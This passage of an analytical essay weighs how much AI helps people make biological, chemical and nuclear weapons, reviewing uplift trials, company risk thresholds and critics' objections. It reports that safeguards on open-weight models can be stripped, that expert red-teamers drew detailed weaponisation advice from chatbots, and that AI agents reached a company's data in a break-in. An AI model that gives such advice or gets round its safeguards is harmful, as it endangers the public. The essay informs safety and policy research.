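A developer can act against weapons misuse in its own product. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a classifier, a second system that checks the model's answers and blocks those that would help with a biological weapon. Amodei says Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. A developer has no such filter for unemployment, because unemployment depends on employers, taxes and labour law.

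Safeguards on a model only work if attackers need that model. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it privately, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove many of its safeguards. Specialised AI tools for biology are even less protected. The report cites one study that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 such tools. Amodei also worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save money, since no law requires them.

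Supporters of safeguards can reply that the most capable models usually come from companies that control access, so protecting these models gains time even if others catch up. Companies that make DNA to order can also stop an attacker by checking whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen. Amodei wants the law to require these checks, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. But if screening by DNA suppliers is important and still this incomplete, the best place to reduce the risk may be outside the AI companies.

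The argument also understates how much developers can do about jobs. They can't set employment policy, but they decide what to build and how to sell it. Amodei says that Anthropic helps its customers look for ways to do more with their existing staff, rather than only ways to cut costs.

### Political neutrality

Almost nobody defends biological terrorism, while people disagree about what counts as bias, how companies should moderate speech and how far the state should protect jobs. A testing programme limited to weapons may therefore survive a change of government, and perhaps even rivalry between states. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but makes a possible exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships" don't want a massive bioterrorist attack and there are already treaties against such weapons.

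The American institute is an example, since its work on biosecurity and chemical weapons survived the narrowing of its remit in 2025.

Alondra Nelson disputes the contrast. She told Albergotti that action on young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and algorithmic surveillance of workers has some support in both American parties. If she is right, an institute could take on several everyday harms without taking a political side. It is also easier to agree that biological weapons are bad than on what to do about them. Limits on open-weight models or closer monitoring of users would affect many people who have no interest in weapons.

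Supporters of a narrow remit can reply that an institute needs only enough agreement to keep working, and that some subjects threaten that agreement more than others. That is a reason for one institute to leave those subjects out, but it doesn't justify giving them a lower priority overall.

### Precaution

Regulators can learn from accidents with most products, but the first clear proof of danger from a pandemic weapon might be an attack. Raman and colleagues therefore want companies and governments to prevent intolerable risks rather than respond after the harm is done. They would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds and err on the side of safety where data are scarce.

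Data on whether AI helps people make weapons are likely to stay scarce. Researchers who test this with a real weapon may break national security law or an international treaty, and publishing the results could help an attacker. They often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, but it is unclear how well the results apply to real weapons.

Precaution requires some evidence that the danger is plausible, or it would justify action against any danger someone can imagine. Amodei admits that a precaution such as a fixed list of safety requirements can use up most of a company's effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest dangers. The usual answer is to act in steps. He first supported laws requiring companies to disclose their tests, and in the later essay he asks for compulsory testing because, he writes, the risks are now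 "clearly here". His main evidence is the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He still treats biological risks as a forecast, writing only that they "may soon follow".

Critics can also apply precaution to their own concerns. Mass unemployment and the decay of democratic institutions might be hard to repair by the time there are statistics to prove them. Raman and colleagues are consistent in applying the precautionary approach to discrimination and economic disruption as well as to weapons. So anyone who uses precaution to justify putting weapons first also needs one of the other arguments, most likely the one about scale.

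### Why the four letters are unequal

These arguments fit biological weapons much better than chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Only a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the place of the attack, which is why Amodei says he worries about biology by far the most.

Chemical weapons come second because they don't reproduce, which makes the scale argument much weaker, though the access argument may still apply. *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) says that lone attackers have so far relied on crude plant poisons such as ricin. Jogalekar thinks AI and other readily available software make the use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable".

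Nuclear and radiological weapons come last, mainly because, as OpenAI noted, the materials are hard to get. A nuclear bomb could kill far more people than a gas attack, so the order within CBRN depends on how much AI would change the danger as well as on how destructive the weapon is. The order also concerns only access to weapons. The scarcity of uranium would offer no protection if a state let an AI system help decide whether to launch missiles it already had.

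The weapons section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only biological and chemical risks, and it says that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention than evaluations of biological risk.

### The dissent among weapons specialists

Some people who work on these weapons for a living think the focus on pandemics has gone too far. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson wrote the article that described Casagrande's test tubes. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank, according to Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

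Hersman and Nelson approve of work on pandemics but say that the field has fixated on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think it gives too little attention to states and organised groups, and to chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't pass from person to person. They argue that each kind of weapon needs its own tests, because building a chemical weapon involves quite different steps from growing a virus, and a model that fails a virus test might still help someone make nerve gas. They add that a person who asks an AI about explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack, and that monitoring only for pandemic threats would miss the warning.

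Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and ordinary explosives. He thinks AI is most likely to assist attacks of this kind. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The Islamic State group has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters.

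Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. He wants companies to give conventional weapons about as much importance as CBRN weapons, and to consider how likely an attack is as well as how large it would be.

Defenders of the pandemic focus usually point to scale again, since even a much better truck bomb kills hundreds, not millions. That only partly answers Brobst, because the attacks he describes are already happening. It doesn't answer Hersman and Nelson's point about testing, because companies that claim to cover chemical weapons need chemical tests, however dangerous viruses are.

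The physician Ashish Jha told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worries less about a state choosing to use a biological weapon than about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Jha has a commercial interest, having founded a company to detect biological threats. But a state laboratory with its own experts could have such an accident without any help from AI, so a filter on a chatbot would also do little to prevent it.

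These specialists want a wider range of weapons on the list. None of them asks companies to shift attention from weapons to jobs or discrimination. But critics outside the weapons field can also make Brobst's demand that companies consider how likely a harm is as well as how large it would be. If that demand justifies more work on truck bombs, it may also justify more work on faulty decisions about benefits, which are even more common.

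### Amodei's five risks

Critics sometimes write as if people who fear biological weapons don't care about work or democracy. Amodei is a clear counterexample. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" suddenly appeared, and he lists five risks:

1. The AI systems might have hostile aims of their own.
2. Terrorists and other destructive people might use them to do far more damage.
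3. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
4. Even peaceful use might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
5. Very rapid change might destabilise society in ways that are hard to foresee.

Biological weapons belong to the second risk, but he writes that people should worry "likely substantially more" about the third. He most fears the Chinese Communist Party, but he also names democratic governments that might turn AI against their own citizens, and AI companies, including by implication his own. He repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though he agrees it was probably not yet displacing jobs when he wrote.

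Amodei has a financial stake in these arguments, since he sells the technology he describes as immensely powerful, and the ban he wants on selling advanced chips to China would also hold back Anthropic's competitors there. But his list shows that one person can have both sets of concerns. He is less even-handed about remedies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he calls for independent testing of the most advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

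He proposes responding to job losses with better statistics, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and, if necessary, long-term income support. To protect citizens from the state, he suggests that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. If an agency stopped someone's benefits, they could use the AI to contest the decision. But he would let the government block a model only for the four dangers he wants tested, so a regulator could block one that might help someone make a biological weapon but not one that was likely to put a million people out of work.

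## How much does AI help people make such weapons?

Researchers have found that AI helps novices a great deal with written questions about biology. In the only large laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, AI did not significantly raise the number of novices who completed the work. Models have improved since then, but researchers do not appear to have published a comparable trial with newer ones.

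### Four kinds of test

| Test | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A model answers hard questions about laboratory work, and researchers compare its score with those of experts | A correct answer doesn't show that anyone could act on it |
| Planning exercise | Volunteers write a plan, some with AI and some with only the internet, and specialists grade it | Nobody carries out the plan |
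| Laboratory trial | Novices do harmless versions of the practical work, with or without AI | It takes months, so the models are often out of date when the results appear |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to draw dangerous advice out of a model | There is usually no comparison group, and specialists know what to ask |

A test can measure how much AI helps only if some people do the same task without it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) criticised one of the first studies for lacking such a comparison group. In that 2023 study, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to help them plan a biological attack. The study's researchers concluded that AI would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found online without the chatbots.

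### What the evidence looked like in 2024

Two larger studies corrected this mistake. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, divided 45 people into teams with and without AI and had their attack plans graded. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. Neither study found that AI made a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the result.

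Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They also objected that the studies tested only access to information, an early stage of an attack. An attacker still has to obtain materials, produce the pathogen and spread it, and no study had measured how better information affects the chance of completing those steps. Several of the reviewers worked at Cohere or Mistral, which sell AI models, but others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

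Their conclusion was reasonable in December 2024, but part of it is now out of date, because models soon began to outperform experts on written tests and the companies changed their assessments. The objection about the later stages of an attack still applies to most of the evidence.

### Written tests and planning exercises

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the American non-profit SecureBio developed. It has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the kind of practical judgement that people had expected chatbots to lack. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities.

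These scores make it harder to rule out a danger, but they don't prove that one exists. METR (2026) explains in a post that companies used to cite biology tests as reassurance, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to replace them. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, companies need another way to show that a model is safe.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

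That comparison makes the novices look somewhat better than they were, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The scores behind the multiplier were also low. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts average accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the assisted novices got most of the problems wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so many participants must have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. This protection may be temporary, because people can learn to use the tools better.

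In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues say that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards, but that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. In a 2026 exercise with doctoral-level biologists, Anthropic reported average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these plans was fully workable.

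All of these figures come from the company that sells the model. It has a reason to overstate the danger, since a dangerous model sounds impressive, and a reason to understate it, since such a model costs more to protect. Still, the results suggest that AI now helps people write better plans, which the 2024 studies did not find.

### What experts get out of chatbots

The most alarming reports come from expert red-teaming. In April 2026, biosecurity specialists who test products for AI companies told the New York Times that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot gave him steps he hadn't thought to ask about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The chatbot's maker added safeguards after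 his test, but he considered them insufficient.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Both sides could be right about the same transcript, because a model may gather scattered public facts into one clear answer and save a reader weeks of searching. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between receiving all the information in one answer and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces.

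Relman's transcripts are good evidence that the safeguards had gaps but, like Casagrande's test tubes, much weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

### The trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the American non-profit Active Site tested how much AI helps novices with biology work in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

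The participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and made them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group had four hours of training and could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

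The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

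Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### Why the trial shows neither safety nor danger

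Only nine people finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, so the difference between 5.2% and 6.6% doesn't show that AI made people worse at the work.

The organisers had expected far more completions. They planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real and fairly large benefit.

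Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten novices out of a large group would succeed without AI, the best guess is that 14 would succeed with it, but any number from about 7 to 26 would fit the data. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little.

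This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because it is post hoc, meaning the researchers chose the analysis after the trial rather than registering it beforehand. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a threefold benefit on a typical task unlikely for these people and these models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall results as a positive trend without statistical significance, which is a fair summary.

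The trial was both easier and harder than what a real attacker would face. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything in secret or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could work for only four hours a day, and many made poor use of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. A determined person with more time might have learned to do better.

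Two of the trial's funders had a representative on its advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind assessment also made it hard for anyone to influence the main result.

Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at METR, wrote that the trial had led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. But he warned against treating it as a replacement for other tests. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and he wants researchers to run such trials about every six months. The cost, $1.9 million, is small by the standards of the AI industry. He thinks the bigger obstacle is finding people who can organise the work.

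### Would newer models do better?

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Many people had attributed the poor results to the novices' lack of *tacit knowledge*, skill acquired through practice that is hard to write down. On this view, better chatbots would not help much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. In one of the core tasks, the original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with asking for the right materials, but many of them had also asked for the wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people began the practical part with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as having started correctly.

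The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so 41% is an upper estimate of what the others would have managed with good advice. But choosing the materials took no manual skill, and a model could do it on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, although the reanalysis can't show how large.

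Britain's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects than Active Site did. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments.

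The fivefold figure concerns written procedures, so it fits the large effects Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks. The statement about laboratory work is harder to interpret, because success with a model doesn't prove that the model was needed. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI. Still, the institute is a government body with no product to sell, and its findings are a reason not to treat the Active Site result as final.

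One trial with novices has used models from 2026, but the participants only made plans and did no lab work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company gave ten people its new model, Beam, and ten others Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Both groups planned how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger from models already available, so it did not include a group with only internet access. The trial therefore could not measure how much more the models help than a search engine does.

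The result, which Reflection reported itself, was not statistically significant. One person with Kimi K3 earned about 85% of that group's combined score, and the other nine shared roughly ten points, so the group's average is not very informative. The average may also be the wrong measure, because an attack needs only one capable person. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

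Better evidence may come from a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain, which has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of its job is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Because the companies are paying for much of the work, the lab will need to be free to publish results they dislike.

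### What the developers concluded

The companies changed their position before the laboratory evidence was available. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry under its framework. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

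The two companies could no longer rule out the danger, but neither had measured it. Righetti defends taking precautions first, because filters take months to develop and a company that waits for a trial to confirm the danger may not have them ready in time. But critics are right to object when people cite such a rating as proof that chatbots can already turn novices into bioterrorists.

Anthropic later made stronger claims. In June 2026, it wrote in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had reached the threshold for known weapons, but still not the threshold for novel weapons.

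These are now claims about what a model can do, rather than admissions of uncertainty. The June statement also concerns someone with money, equipment and training, while Active Site's trial tested novices. A trained person can check the model's advice and act on it, so a model may help that person a great deal while doing little for a beginner. Both findings describe the model before the company adds its filters, a version most users will never see.

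Outsiders can't fully check the findings, because companies withhold the details that would most help an attacker. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who asked for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons in an open letter, according to Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear*. The letter shows that rival companies agree on the danger, but it adds no new measurements to their reports.

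### Why attacks are so rare

The anthrax letters of 2001 were the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why there have been so few. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and poorly suited to most purposes. Besides the drawbacks that Amodei concedes, an attacker can't control when a virus spreads, and can't protect allies with a vaccine without giving the plan away. Bombs and guns are cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

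Two specialists estimated for Olvera how many people in the United States have the necessary skill and laboratory access. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone. Michael Montague, who made stricter assumptions about skill and about working unnoticed, estimated 40 to 70. Because experts disagree by a factor of a hundred about how many people could do this today, nobody can say with confidence how many more could do it with AI.

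An attack also requires many steps to succeed one after another. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that an attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. She thinks AI helps substantially with obtaining what the attacker needs, but that most of the later steps are physical and depend on experience. In her view, improving a few steps leaves the overall odds extremely low.

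The same arithmetic can also support a more worried reading. If AI raised the odds at two of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the overall chance of success would rise from about 0.8% to 2.5%, which is still low but more than three times as high. Olvera's calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. At the original 50% odds, a person who could try every step twice would complete all seven about 13% of the time, although each extra attempt takes time and money and increases the risk of discovery.

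Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. They evidently believed that other barriers would still stop most attackers. Even so, a doubling would matter a great deal if the outbreak could kill millions.

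Some of these barriers may weaken. AI agents can increasingly run biological design software themselves, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. This lets people use the software who couldn't before, and lets experts test far more designs. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. That was legitimate research in a professional facility. If such services became widely available without checks on their customers, lack of manual skill would be less of a barrier than it was in Active Site's trial.

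Governments can also strengthen other barriers, such as controls on DNA orders. Biosecurity experts praised new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, though with reservations, according to a report in the journal Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

### Has it happened yet?

There is no documented case of a biological attack that AI made possible, according to Transformer. None of the five suspected cases of misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved an attack. The Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas involved ordinary explosives.

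The absence of attacks since capable chatbots appeared is only slightly reassuring. If there was one fatal attack in the forty or so years before then, and AI doubled the rate, there would now be one every twenty years on average. Three or four years without an attack would be likely at either rate. The record does count against any claim that AI has already made such attacks easy and common.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

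Almost all of this evidence concerns biology, and none of the trials described here had novices attempt a chemical task. The AI Security Institute reports that models are improving at dangerous chemical tasks too. Anthropic's threshold covers chemical and biological weapons together, so reaching it does not by itself show how much a model helps with chemical weapons.

There is hardly any public evidence about how much AI helps people make nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, announced a classifier they had worked on together. It is meant to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic said the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The agency could contribute knowledge about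 warning signs that a company would not be allowed to know about.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, told WIRED that the project was security theatre. She argued that if Anthropic never trained its model on nuclear secrets, the model's failure to reveal any is not evidence of how well the tests or the filter work. She also saw no scientific basis for assuming that a model would develop such knowledge without being trained on it.

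Her objection is a strong argument against presenting the classifier as proof that Anthropic has averted a nuclear danger. The 96% figure measures how well a filter recognises a type of conversation, and it would be the same whether or not the model could help a bomb-maker. Supporters can reasonably answer that the filter is a precaution that takes little effort, in case models become more capable, and that the cooperation gives other agencies an example to copy.

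## What do the critics object to?

Khlaaf's complaint about the nuclear classifier depends on doubting that AI adds much to the danger, but most of the critics' other objections don't. Those concern the harms that companies leave off their lists, how companies measure safety, the money they stand to make, and the people who had no say in the ranking. Some critics accept that AI could help someone make a biological weapon but still object to what companies and governments do about it.

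### Military uses of AI

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers worry so much about chatbots helping to build CBRN weapons that they overlook how armed forces already use AI to watch people and choose targets. Its main examples are Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, drawing on the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, describes Lavender as a tool that drew up lists of people to kill. Where's Daddy tracked those people so that the army could bomb them at home, usually at night and with their families present.

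Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three systems is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose system behind ChatGPT. They connect these systems to foundation models through personal data. Companies train commercial models on large amounts of it, copied from the web or bought from data brokers. Attackers can recover parts of this data just by questioning a model, so a hostile army could use a commercial model to help identify and track civilians.

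Two policies prompted by worry about CBRN would not prevent this. One would regulate only models trained with a very large amount of computing. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2024 almost no model reached it. The other policy would keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) secret, which doesn't help if people can extract the data by asking ordinary questions.

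Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to treat personal data in commercial models as a security risk and to make limits on the sale of such data also cover models trained on it. They want armed forces to trace the origin of every part of a military AI system and to find out whether they can build models that aren't based on commercial ones. They also want limits on government purchases of data that would otherwise require a warrant.

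Evidence for their concern has grown since 2024. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that American officials have confirmed using AI to assist air strikes in Iran. Asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the American defence department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. In June 2026 a group of organisations warned in a joint statement, published by the Association for Progressive Communications, that AI in military "kill chains" creates new risks for accountability.

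Safety researchers can answer that a general who orders an air strike acts for a government, and that a company's test for dangerous capabilities is the wrong tool for restraining him. Khlaaf and colleagues also do not show that the attention to CBRN caused the neglect of military AI, which might have happened anyway. Anthropic has been among the companies most concerned about biological weapons, yet it also tried to limit how armed forces use its models, and Hehir reports that the American government tried to retaliate. But the objection is right about the frameworks themselves, since none of the five compared earlier has a threshold for surveillance or military targeting.

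### What engineers mean by safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean taking terms from safety engineering and redefining them.

In fields such as nuclear power, safety work starts with a decision about how much risk society will tolerate. Regulators turn this into a threshold, often a number. On one industrial scale, a protective system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the loosest level may fail at most once in ten. Engineers then write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

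OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is that a model gives a novice "meaningfully" more help, without a figure to define it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set targets, whereas engineers use them to show that a system meets a target already set. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful answers.

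They also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model for safety in the abstract. Aviation regulators certify specific aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. A model's score on a set of puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether it would be safe in a military command system. They worry that officials who read "safety case" will assume that a product meets standards it has never had to meet.

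This objection has good support. Company frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues judged them by the standards of established risk management. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face break-in well before they reached the company's data. The institute also reports her view that Anthropic's first safety policy already paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to everyday failures such as chatbot errors.

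The best reply is that the older methods fit some machines better than others. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick, but an attacker looks for the one weak point in a safeguard and uses it repeatedly, so an average failure rate may be misleading. A capability test measures what a malicious person could do with a model, which a safety case for one intended use might not cover. Khlaaf and West partly accept this, since they say adding systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be constructive. They also admit that agreeing on tolerable risks can take decades, and companies need some kind of test in the meantime.

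The critics write that "AI safety" proponents are using fears of an arms race to speed up the military adoption of AI. This description is too broad because it doesn't fit Bengio or Scher, whose warnings are reasons not to speed it up.

Kasirzadeh shares the preference for established engineering but wants to keep considering unlikely catastrophes. She proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and independent bodies that audit models and repeat companies' tests. Both would help address the risks of biological weapons as well as faulty hiring software.

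### Work as a safety problem

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty make the most direct case for adding jobs to the agenda in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025). They call the existing work on biosecurity and cybersecurity "pressing" but argue that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's working lives. They describe six risks:

1. *Technical debt.* Companies race to release systems that they have not tested properly, and society deals with the consequences later. As jobs become less secure, people find it harder to plan their saving and borrowing over a lifetime.
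2. *Automation that outpaces adaptation.* Highly skilled workers gain, while others lose their jobs or see their pay stagnate.
3. *Less shared prosperity.* The profits go mainly to the owners of AI companies, and workers lose bargaining power.
4. *Unequal access between countries.* Poorer countries become dependent on AI that richer countries build and control.
5. *Weaker learning.* Students and researchers skip the effort that produces understanding. In one study, students who leaned on GPT-4 for maths practice did worse when they had to work alone.
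6. *Exploitation of creative work.* Companies train models on copyrighted books, music and images without permission or fair pay.

Hazra and colleagues want governments to modernise unemployment insurance and pay for retraining. They call for more competition and for open models, with training data and weights that anyone can inspect. They also want institutions to distinguish human writing from AI writing, and they propose a law requiring companies to watermark AI output with a hidden signal. They think a law is necessary because each company fears that a watermark would make its product less attractive, so none adds one, even though the industry might benefit if all did. They want workers to take part in making AI policy so that companies don't capture their regulators.

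For creators, the critics recommend compulsory disclosure of training data and royalties based on how much each work contributes to a model. One proposal they cite uses the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that gives each contributor the average value their work adds across all the orders in which the works could be added. Suppose a model would earn £60 if trained only on archive A, £30 if trained only on archive B, and £120 if trained on both. Archive A adds £60 if it comes first and £90 if it comes second, so it receives £75. Archive B adds £30 or £60, so it receives £45, and the two payments add up to £120. A real scheme would have to approximate these values, because millions of works have too many possible combinations to calculate.

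One objection to the paper is that markets adapt. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that the Industrial Revolution eventually created new kinds of work, and a later section examines employment data for evidence of whether AI will do the same. Another objection is that AI safety should cover only catastrophes. Hazra and colleagues reply that smaller harms can build up until they cause one. For example, inequality could make a society too unstable to withstand a shock. But they concede more than they need to, because this reply makes unemployment important mainly as a possible cause of catastrophe, when losing a livelihood is already a serious harm.

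One can also reasonably ask why these concerns should be called safety. Labour ministries can reform unemployment insurance and unions can negotiate over automation, but a virologist in a testing institute can do neither. The label is more useful for AI researchers, who decide which tasks to automate and what to measure. Hazra and colleagues want them to consider the effect on workers when they make those decisions, before a ministry or union would normally get involved.

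The critics present their proposal as an addition to existing safety work, but the call for open models conflicts with that work because safeguards against weapons misuse are easier to remove from open models. It also conflicts with the call for compulsory watermarking, because users may be able to remove the watermarks too.

### False precision

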